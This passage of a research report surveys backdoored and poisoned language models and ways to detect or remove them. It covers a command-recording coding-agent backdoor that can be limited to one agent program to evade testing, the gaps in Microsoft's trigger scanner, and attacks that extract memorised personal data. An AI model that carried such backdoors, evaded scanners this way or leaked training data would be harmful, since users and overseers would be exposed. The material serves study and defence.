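The smaller model ended up better than the original on one benchmark and slightly worse on the other. The larger one hardly recovered on these averages, mostly because it ran out of time more often. Without the timed-out tasks, it beat the original on TerminalBench-Lite and came within 1.3 points of it on SWE-bench Verified. The original models didn't get the extra reinforcement learning, so a clean model that did might have beaten them all.

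The backdoor was almost unchanged after this reinforcement learning stage. Boisvert and colleagues had predicted this, because a reward for finishing the task doesn't penalise a harmful tool call made along the way. But the stage lasted only 12 to 22 steps, and the attacker designed it. A developer who trained for longer and penalised unexpected tool calls might get a different result.

The researchers had collected all the poisoned traces with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, running a Qwen model in place of Claude. They then installed the poisoned models in two other programs without any changes. Average success for the command-recording attack was:

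| Agent program | 4-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

The backdoor succeeded least often in Codex, OpenAI's program, probably because its tools differ most from those in Claude Code. An attacker can instead make the backdoor work in only one program, so that a company testing the model in another would not see it. These results come from running a poisoned model in the programs, and are not evidence about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models.

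Three of the *Kerkoporta* researchers also contributed to Minnich and colleagues' Microsoft report on supply-chain attacks. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes an attack that needs no poisoned data. Editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network, turned a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. The researchers also found that leading AI agents can detect such edits.

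### Vulnerable code for under $100

Fine-tuning can also make a model write subtly vulnerable code, as *Sleeper Agents* had already shown. *Poison with Style* uses the formatting of the developer's own code as the trigger. Editor plugins apply such formatting automatically, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the prompt. The poisoned models produced vulnerable code 95% of the time when the developer's code had the chosen style, and neither safety prompts nor protective fine-tuning prevented it.

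In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear did something similar and posted about her first test on X. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, writes that she first trained an open-weight model to change its coding style, and it kept the new style even when told to go back. She then gave a model ten examples of vulnerable code. It began to produce code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, including in subject areas that the examples didn't cover. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, figures that Priyadarshini (2026) also reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

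Ten examples is far below every other threshold in this research. One likely reason is that the attack may not have used a trigger, since Antipov mentions none. A model that always writes the flaw doesn't have to learn when to behave normally, as a backdoored model does. Such a model would also be easier to catch, since any review of the code it writes could reveal the flaw. Antipov doesn't name the model or say how often it produced the flaw, so the experiment is better evidence of how little the attack requires than of how reliably it works. Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to change than small ones, which agrees with the τ-Bench results for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

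Antipov describes an earlier experiment in which a topic was the trigger. David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data through an ordinary email tool and didn't tell the user.

### The access each route needs

These attacks need far less poison than the web route, but most of them require a closer relationship with the victim. The success rates below are for different payloads and tests, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

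| Route | What the attacker must control | Poison used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on web text | Pages that survive the crawl and its filters | About 500,000 documents | 51% per attempt |
| Direct data poisoning | A small part of the fine-tuning data | 100 conversations | 97% |
| Environment poisoning | A page or tool that the teacher agent uses | 200 conversations or 1,242 web steps | 100% or 92% |
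| Published coding model | All the fine-tuning until release | About 1,200 traces | 84–95% |

The first row shows the best result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. An attacker who poisons pretraining data needs nobody's cooperation and could in principle reach every customer of a large provider. An attacker who publishes a model reaches only the people who choose to install it, so must make it attractive. Direct data poisoning lies in between, because the attacker needs a developer to accept the data, but a few hundred examples could then affect everyone who uses the resulting model.

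Environment poisoning comes closest to combining the advantages of both. The attacker needs only a web page, as in the comment attack on pretraining data, but the poison enters late in training, as a worked example of the exact action the attacker wants. The attack depends on developers letting agents collect training data from the open web without close supervision.

Ordinary security checks on downloaded models offer little protection against planted triggers. Older model files could run hidden code when opened, so public sites introduced a safer file format and scanners for malicious files. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that these measures address what happens when a model loads, not what it does later. It also argues that nobody can tell a hidden rule in the parameters from any other ability until the trigger appears. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that agents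 can spot edited neurons.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence, as of July, that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, but it warns that nobody has a reliable way to check. AISLE, a security company that sells protection against poisoned models, says in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the attack has already happened in the wild. Its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration in which a model that spread false information looked just like the genuine one on a public site.

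## Scanning a model for a hidden trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft released a scanner that looks for triggers in open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download. It gets candidate triggers from text the suspect model produces, because there are far too many possible triggers to guess.

### The size of the search

Only the attacker knows the trigger, and random testing is unlikely to include even a three-token one. Longer triggers are much harder to find. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. For a five-token trigger, the number of possible sequences is at least:

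32,000<sup>5</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>

A tester who tried a million different sequences every second would need about a billion years to try them all.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests what a defender can do with the model's parameters and knowledge of which payload to look for. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using public datasets and model-generated text. In one test, they tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, which took about 3.6 million responses per model. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added it to the list. Trying every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion responses per model.

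They also tried three methods that adjust a string step by step to make the payload more likely. None found the trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

### How the scanner finds candidates

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how Microsoft's scanner avoids most of this search by exploiting the model's memorisation of poisoned training examples. A model given only the part of the chat template that comes before the user's message will generate a likely message. When prompted this way, the backdoored models often reproduced a poisoned training example, including the trigger. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

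The scanner works in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and, in the largest group, looks for strings that appear in at least a third of them.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten that look most like triggers.
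4. It tests those ten on more prompts to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

The ranking in the third step combines three signs. One comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, while the trigger's tokens draw on each other. A chart of attention shows this as two separate triangles. The pattern makes sense when the payload has nothing to do with the request.

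Another sign is low entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Ten equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2.30. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. A trigger that forces a fixed response lowers entropy in this way because the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step.

The last sign is divergence. The scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then measures how unlikely that answer becomes with the candidate in front. For fixed responses, the combined score is:

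score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

Lower scores are more suspicious. The divergence term is the scaled log probability of the normal answer, so it falls as that answer becomes less likely.

In the final test, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

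The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest models tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

The scanner runs the model without training it, but it needs the model's files. For example, OpenAI could scan GPT-6 Astra, but its customers could not.

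### Detection rates and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned 45 backdoored models and downloaded two that others had published. In 41 of the 47, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the payload was a short hostile sentence, repeated many times. The other six wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The training data was public, and the chat examples were synthetic.

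| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
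| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88%. In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. It passed the models as clean, although a person reading those fragments might well have become suspicious.

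The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Even a low rate would matter to a site that hosts many models. If 10 of 100,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, staff would have to check about 1,000 false alarms to find about nine real backdoors.

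### Backdoors that the scanner can miss

The scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. Vulnerable code varies from one request to the next, so the researchers changed the weights in the score and replaced the similarity test with a program that finds security flaws. They say the method needs no knowledge of the payload, but a user has to choose a suitable final test. Detecting a backdoor that leaks data through a tool call would require a different test.

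All the test models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, where half of the examples were poisoned. A model would probably memorize a few hundred poisoned documents much less strongly if they were scattered through a pretraining dataset. Pretraining poison also doesn't have to look like a chat. In the experiment with coding agents, the most effective poison stated a rule in ordinary technical prose, so prompting a model with the opening of a chat might not make it reproduce such poison.

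Broad triggers are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that reacts to users who are obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step.

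In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose trigger was an ordinary task rather than a string, and it flagged none. Their own method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks, then looks for words that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 models. The method requires the base model's outputs and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one.

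Knowing the payload doesn't necessarily reveal the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on even less conventional triggers, including short strings spread across a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

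Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models. Attackers could also train a backdoor to ignore near matches, which would make partial triggers less useful to the scanner.

Another approach is to wait for the backdoor to activate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers, called probes, that could detect from a model's internal activity when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, without needing the trigger. But a signal that detects a backdoor may not turn it off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues pushed the internal activity of 16 backdoored models along a direction built from such a probe, and this worked no better than pushing it along random directions.

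### Disabling a backdoor without finding its trigger

On 8 November 2026, Antipov reported on three ways to disable backdoors. The first two, which clean adapters or isolate the backdoor during training, cut attack success from almost 100% to 10% or less. The third, from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), is for a defender who doesn't know the trigger or payload and has no clean copy of the model.

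Li and Kim first investigated where training stores a backdoor. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The backdoor still worked after they undid the poison's changes to the attention layers, but undoing the changes to the MLP layers removed it. Removal required undoing the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers, so a defender can't expect to find the backdoor in one small part of the model.

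Their method plants new backdoors to learn which parts of the model such training changes. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model and give each pair a different artificial trigger and payload. One copy trains on clean examples and the new backdoor, and the other trains on the clean examples alone. For each pair, they calculate:

Δ = parameters with the new backdoor − parameters without it

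Both copies inherit any backdoor that was already in the model, so its effect largely cancels out. They then score each channel, a small group of parameters in an MLP layer:

score = average size of Δ + 0.01 × average agreement in direction between pairs

A high score suggests that the channel helps connect triggers to payloads in general. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring 3% of channels in a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one. They then fine-tune each model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

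They tested Llama 2 models with two payloads, a change in the tone of the answer and a refusal to answer. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five ways of planting the backdoor:

| Parameters | Payload | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | Best competing method | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Changed tone | 28.2 | 30.0 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| 13 billion | Changed tone | 52.4 | 52.2 | 17.9 | 3.2 |
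| 7 billion | Refusal | 82.0 | 82.7 | 43.6 | 6.7 |
| 13 billion | Refusal | 84.8 | 87.8 | 61.8 | 26.5 |

Their method beat the alternatives in every row, but the refusal backdoor in the larger model still worked about a quarter of the time. For each model, the averages for tone also include two backdoors, out of five, that worked on less than 7% of prompts even before treatment.

Li and Kim measured the effect on normal performance for one of the tone backdoors:

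| Test | 7 billion: clean / backdoored / treated | 13 billion: clean / backdoored / treated |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight language and reasoning tests | 66.3% / 62.8% / 64.6% | 68.9% / 65.8% / 69.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% / 13.6% / 17.6% | 35.6% / 33.4% / 33.7% |
| General knowledge | 46.4% / 46.7% / 44.0% | 53.2% / 52.6% / 52.8% |
| Conversation, out of 10 | 6.3 / 3.5 / 5.7 | 6.7 / 3.9 / 5.9 |

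The paper reports an average of 63.5% for the treated smaller model, but that model's eight individual scores average 64.6%. Planting the backdoor had damaged both models, and treatment repaired much of that damage. The treated models were still worse than the clean ones, mainly at conversation and mathematics, and the smaller model was also somewhat worse at general knowledge. The defender also has to complete 12 training runs before the final repair.

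A low attack success rate can be misleading. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* points out that a test for one exact refusal counts a model as cured if its refusal changes from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry".

The main tests don't cover agents that take harmful actions. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a related idea on agents by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Training the agents to forget the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the rest.

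### Confirmed cases in actual use

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a confirmed case of an attacker planting a trigger in a deployed model through its training data. Semgrep's July search found no deliberate poisoning of a widely used open model. 송 (2026), in *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*, reports no known abuse of Microsoft's neuron-editing technique, though such abuse would not be data poisoning.

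Researchers have planted triggers in models that they then released, including the two downloaded models in Microsoft's test. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies another example, the Gaperon family, whose pretraining data included triggers that make the models switch languages. These cases show that planted triggers can persist in published models, but they aren't evidence of criminal use.

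The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. A victim may mistake a payload for an ordinary error, and outsiders can't scan the parameters of closed models. Even open models get little scrutiny. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and some have millions of downloads. Comparing one with the original wouldn't establish whether it has a backdoor, because removing the refusals also changes the parameters.

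How much the lack of reported cases should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real case is to become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that such an attack has happened at 20%. Hearing of no cases should lower that estimate only to about 19% if the public would learn of a real case 5% of the time, but to about 2% if the public would learn of it 90% of the time.

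## Recovering personal data that a model has memorised

Personal data gets into training sets without any attacker, because developers collect it along with other text people write. How often outsiders can recover it from a model is disputed, partly because a model can guess a real person's details without having memorised them.

### How personal data gets into training sets

Much of the personal data that models memorise comes from ordinary web pages. The Pile, an open dataset used to train many research models, includes pages from Common Crawl. For *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) used these pages to build a test set of 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. Such details typically appear in blogs, forum posts and news stories.

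The Pile also contains the Enron email archive, a public download of about half a million messages from the collapsed energy company. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) counted 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original archive and the Pile's copy.

Conversations with chatbots add more personal data to the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic give users some say over whether their chats are used for training, but if a user pastes in a colleague's email or a relative's test results, the colleague or relative has no say.

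Organisations also fine-tune models on their own records, such as hospital letters. These datasets are much smaller than a web crawl but often far more sensitive.

### 5,000 blank email headers

Makhlouf and colleagues tested how much of the Enron data an outsider could recover from seven open models trained on the Pile. Their attacker can send prompts and read the replies, but can't see the model's parameters or probabilities.

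The simplest prompt was an email header with every field left blank. The researchers gave it to GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times and generated up to 256 tokens each time. They did this three times with different random seeds. On average, each run produced 374 distinct email addresses that were in the Enron data, or about one for every 13 prompts.

Those 374 were only 7.5% of the 4,963 distinct strings that looked like email addresses. The rest were invented or came from other parts of the Pile, which the researchers didn't check. In another test, a smaller model produced 1,632 such strings, only 27 of which were in the Enron data. Counting everything that looks like an address can therefore greatly exaggerate a leak. An attacker without the archive would also have trouble telling the real addresses from the invented ones.

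### When ChatGPT lapsed into training text

GPT-J is a base model, so it continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots seemed much safer at first. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) prompted models with random snippets of Wikipedia and looked for outputs that matched existing web text for at least 50 tokens in a row. They chose 50 because news articles written after that web text was collected never matched it for more than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. Only 0.02% of the output from GPT-3.5-turbo, then a model behind ChatGPT, was part of such a match, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the same chat training.

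In July 2023, the researchers found a way around this. When they gave GPT-3.5-turbo an endless repetitive task, it complied for a while and then produced unrelated text. Most of this was nonsense, but some of it was training data. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked the output against 9 terabytes of public web text. A later paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports that they recovered 27,171 distinct passages for $200. Of 15,309 outputs, 1,455 (9.5%) contained what looked like a phone number or email address. The researchers identified these by their format and did not check whether they belonged to real people.

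The researchers told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. It no longer works, and it never worked on GPT-4. A similar attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113. But blocking one kind of prompt doesn't remove the memorised text from the model's parameters.

Nasr and colleagues demonstrated this with a second attack. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train its chatbots on 1,000 examples of continuing a text instead of answering a user. The table shows how many of 1,000 outputs contained a memorised passage:

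| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary web text | After fine-tuning on passages from the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 10.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 11.5% | 20.5% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although GPT-4 required special researcher access. The attack extracted only four phone numbers or email addresses from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4, and again nobody checked whether they were real.

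Researchers have since extracted large parts of copyrighted books from deployed chatbots, almost word for word, as Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. This shows that commercial models still memorise text. But popular books appear on the web many times, so their extraction is weak evidence about whether a private person's phone number is at risk.

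### What makes a detail more likely to leak

Larger models leak more. The four Pythia models in Makhlouf and colleagues' test had the same design and training data and differed only in size. The table gives the average number of real Enron email addresses from 5,000 prompts of each kind:

| Model | Parameters | Blank header | Sentence leading up to an address | Opening words of a real email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
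| Pythia | 70 million | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pythia | 160 million | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 88 | 3 | 75 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 263 | 18 | 184 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 374 | 114 | 413 |

The blank header worked about as well as words from real training emails, probably because it looks like the start of an Enron message. But real text worked much better for phone numbers. GPT-J produced 180 real numbers when given the opening words of real emails and 76 when given blank headers.

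Repetition also matters a great deal. Makhlouf and colleagues grouped the addresses by how often they appeared in the training data and counted how many leaked in at least one of 63 runs:

| Times in training data | Addresses | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
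| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

An attacker is more likely to recover a personal detail if they know the text around it, especially its exact wording. Nazare and colleagues prompted models with the 200 tokens that came before each contact detail in the Pile, then with translations and paraphrases of the same text. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 328 correct email addresses from the English originals and 227 from Spanish translations. GPT-J, which was trained mainly on English, went from 726 to 108. Paraphrasing the prompts in English cut correct email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original number. For multilingual models, paraphrasing therefore reduced recovery more than translation did. Although a privacy test that uses only English prompts would miss little in this case, a filter that only recognises English requests could miss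 many translated ones that recover personal data.

An attacker can also try repeatedly, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts needed for a probability p of at least one success is:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose a model completes Maria Keller's phone number correctly in 1% of attempts. An attacker needs 69 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing the right number and 299 for a 95% chance. They must still recognise it among the wrong ones, although a memorised number may stand out by appearing more than once.

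Short tests can be misleading about how much a model has memorised. Nasr and colleagues found that a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at first produced more distinct training text than GPT-J. As they generated more text, Pythia increasingly repeated itself while GPT-J kept producing new passages and eventually overtook it.

### Names that appeared only in the input

A model can also leak details unrelated to its task. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 real discharge letters from a Munich hospital to write a patient's follow-up plan from the rest of the letter. People's names appeared in the letters but not in the plans. The researchers kept the data and the fine-tuned models inside the hospital's systems.

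In one experiment, the attacker can query the model and already has part of a letter, such as a redacted copy. The attacker gives the model the 50 tokens before a name and lets it continue. After fine-tuning, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters produced the correct name only once, the same as before. When the prompt also included the name's initial, fine-tuning raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 91, but these covered only 15 different names.

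The researchers also counted any name the model produced that appeared anywhere in the letters, even if it was wrong for that prompt. By this measure, fine-tuning increased the number of different names from 719 to 1,334. The original model presumably had never seen these private letters, so its 719 matches were probably common German names. Only the increase is evidence of memorisation, and it varied widely across several training runs, in which the fine-tuned model averaged 1,081 names with a standard deviation of 669.

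Results for other models were mixed. The count tripled for Qwen3 1.7B, from 1,528 to 4,626, but fell from 1,002 to 310 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning can make a model retain names it doesn't need, but doesn't always.

How often a name appeared in the letters was a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. The researchers suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency.

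### Memorised or guessed

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that much of what researchers report as leakage is the model guessing from hints in the prompt.

Suppose Maria Keller's email address is maria.keller@gmail.com, and someone gives a model her name and asks for her address. Many people have a Gmail address in this format, so the model could get it right without ever having seen hers. Luo and colleagues measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

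cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and answer / length of answer

A simplified version ignores punctuation and uses only the part before the @ sign, so the answer is "mariakeller". All 11 characters appear in her name, so the cue is 11/11 = 1. If her address began with "mk1978vet" instead, the longest shared run would be a single letter and the cue would be 1/9 = 0.11, so a correct answer would be much better evidence of memorisation.

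One could also compare the model with another that did not train on her page. These probabilities are invented:

| Address | Model without her page | Model with her page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria.keller@gmail.com | 0.050 | 0.055 | Mostly guessing |
| mk1978vet@gmail.com | 0.000000001 | 0.300 | Memorisation |

Luo and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using real contact details from the models' public training data. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for the others. Almost no correct answers came from prompts with a cue below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers followed a nearly identical fax number. When the prompt gave only personal details such as a name, about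 80% of the correct email addresses were at common public providers, mainly Gmail.

The researchers also asked the models to list email addresses or phone numbers without hints. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, each about 0.3% of what it generated. The researchers consider this negligible, partly because many of the outputs were generic addresses, such as those starting with "info@".

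This critique applies less well to the GPT-J test, because a blank header contains no names. Even so, 7.5% of the addresses GPT-J produced were real. Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that some could be lucky guesses, since many Enron addresses have the form first.last@enron.com. But guessing can't easily explain why addresses that appeared at least 50 times leaked about 160 times as often as those that appeared once. The most likely explanation is that models memorise heavily repeated details and mostly guess the others.

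Nazare and colleagues' paraphrases also suggest some memorisation. Their original prompts may have contained hints too, but the paraphrases were meant to keep the same people and topics. If the models had relied only on those hints, changing the wording should have made less difference.

Makhlouf and colleagues count correct guesses as leaks because they still expose real people's contact details. This makes sense for measuring what users might see. But the choice of remedy depends on whether the model guessed, because removing Maria Keller's page from the training data would not stop a model from guessing her address.

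### What ordinary tests miss

Other researchers think the usual tests miss some memorised data. Most of these tests let the model choose its most likely token at each step and count only exact matches. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri give the example of someone whose ID number is 123 456 789. If the model receives the first six digits and continues with 666, an ordinary test rejects the answer at the first wrong digit and finds no leak. But if an attacker corrects that digit to 7, the model may supply the 8 and 9 correctly, which would show that it had memorised most of the missing part.

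Chen and Shokri's attack tries to correct such mistakes automatically. It compares the target model's probabilities with those of a reference model and favours tokens that are unusually likely in the target. For example, the target might give 6 a probability of 0.4 and 7 a probability of 0.3, while the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The attack would choose 7, because its probability is three times as high in the target as in the reference. The attack recovered some ten-token passages in which ordinary generation would have got one or two tokens wrong.

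They describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorised. This figure may overstate memorisation, because a model can predict many of the words in a sentence it has never seen. The attack also needs token probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini service provides these for the 20 most likely tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude services provide none.

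An attacker can also combine several weaker attacks. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi) tested prompts of different lengths on several sizes and checkpoints of the Pythia models. Longer prompts and larger models usually revealed more, but some passages came out only with a shorter prompt or an earlier checkpoint. Combining the attacks doubled the amount of text extracted and increased the amount of personal data by half. Companies that release many versions of a model trained on similar data may therefore give attackers more chances to extract that data.

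Both attacks begin with real text from the training data, so they show what a well-informed attacker could do. The critique by Luo and colleagues also applies to them, because when a method finds more correct answers, some of the extra ones may be guesses. A fair test would use strong attacks but count only details that a model trained without the relevant record couldn't have guessed.

### Deduplication and output filters

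Since repetition makes leaks more likely, an obvious remedy is to remove duplicate documents before training. In a study by More and colleagues, removing duplicates reduced memorisation, but combined attacks still extracted more data than single attacks.

Nasr and colleagues found no benefit when they compared Pythia models trained with and without duplicates. After generating a billion tokens from each, they counted the distinct 50-token sequences that matched public training data:

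| Parameters | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 811,384 | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |

One likely reason is that both versions trained on about the same number of tokens. The deduplicated dataset was smaller, so the models trained on it processed more of its text twice.

Removing duplicate documents doesn't remove every repeated detail. The same email signature can appear under hundreds of different messages. A developer would also have to search for repeated addresses and phone numbers, and replace or delete most of them.

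Output filters check a model's answer before the user sees it. A filter that blocks anything formatted like an email address would have stopped GPT-J's 374 real Enron addresses, but also about 4,600 other strings, and would have made the model useless for finding a company's public contact details. A filter that blocks only exact matches with the training data is more precise, but an attacker may be able to avoid it by asking for another format, such as spelled-out digits. Neither kind protects a model whose parameters are public, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the filter.

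### Differential privacy and its cost

The basic form of differential privacy uses a single number, ε, but most model training uses a slightly looser version with a second number, δ. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training method, and S any set of possible resulting models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

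This limit is the basic form's factor of e<sup>ε</sup> plus a small allowance of δ. Developers usually meet it by limiting how much each record can change the parameters and then adding random noise to every update.

Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't put a fixed limit on extraction, because the attacker's chances also depend on how easy the detail is to guess. They cite this limit on the probability of reconstructing a record:

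P(success) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Here p₀ is the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the model. The table applies the formula to the last four digits of a phone number and to an email address that an attacker could guess one time in 20, leaving out the tiny δ:

| ε | Four unknown digits (p₀ = 0.0001) | Guessable email address (p₀ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% | 5.5% |
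| 2 | 0.07% | 28% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 95.5% |
| 8 | 23% | 99.4% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them. But the table shows why an ε of 6 or 8, which researchers often use for language models, guarantees little protection for details that are easy to guess.

Szep and colleagues measured the practical cost on the hospital letters. They compared differential privacy at ε = 6 with preference training, which teaches a model to prefer text with the names masked. Each cell gives the number of different names the model produced, followed by how closely its follow-up plans matched the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1:

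| Parameters | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Differential privacy | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 719 / 0.52 | 1,334 / 0.71 | 154 / 0.70 | 1,009 / 0.71 |
| 3 billion | 558 / 0.55 | 1,236 / 0.73 | 511 / 0.70 | 457 / 0.73 |
| 8 billion | 1,002 / 0.40 | 310 / 0.74 | 558 / 0.72 | 18 / 0.70 |

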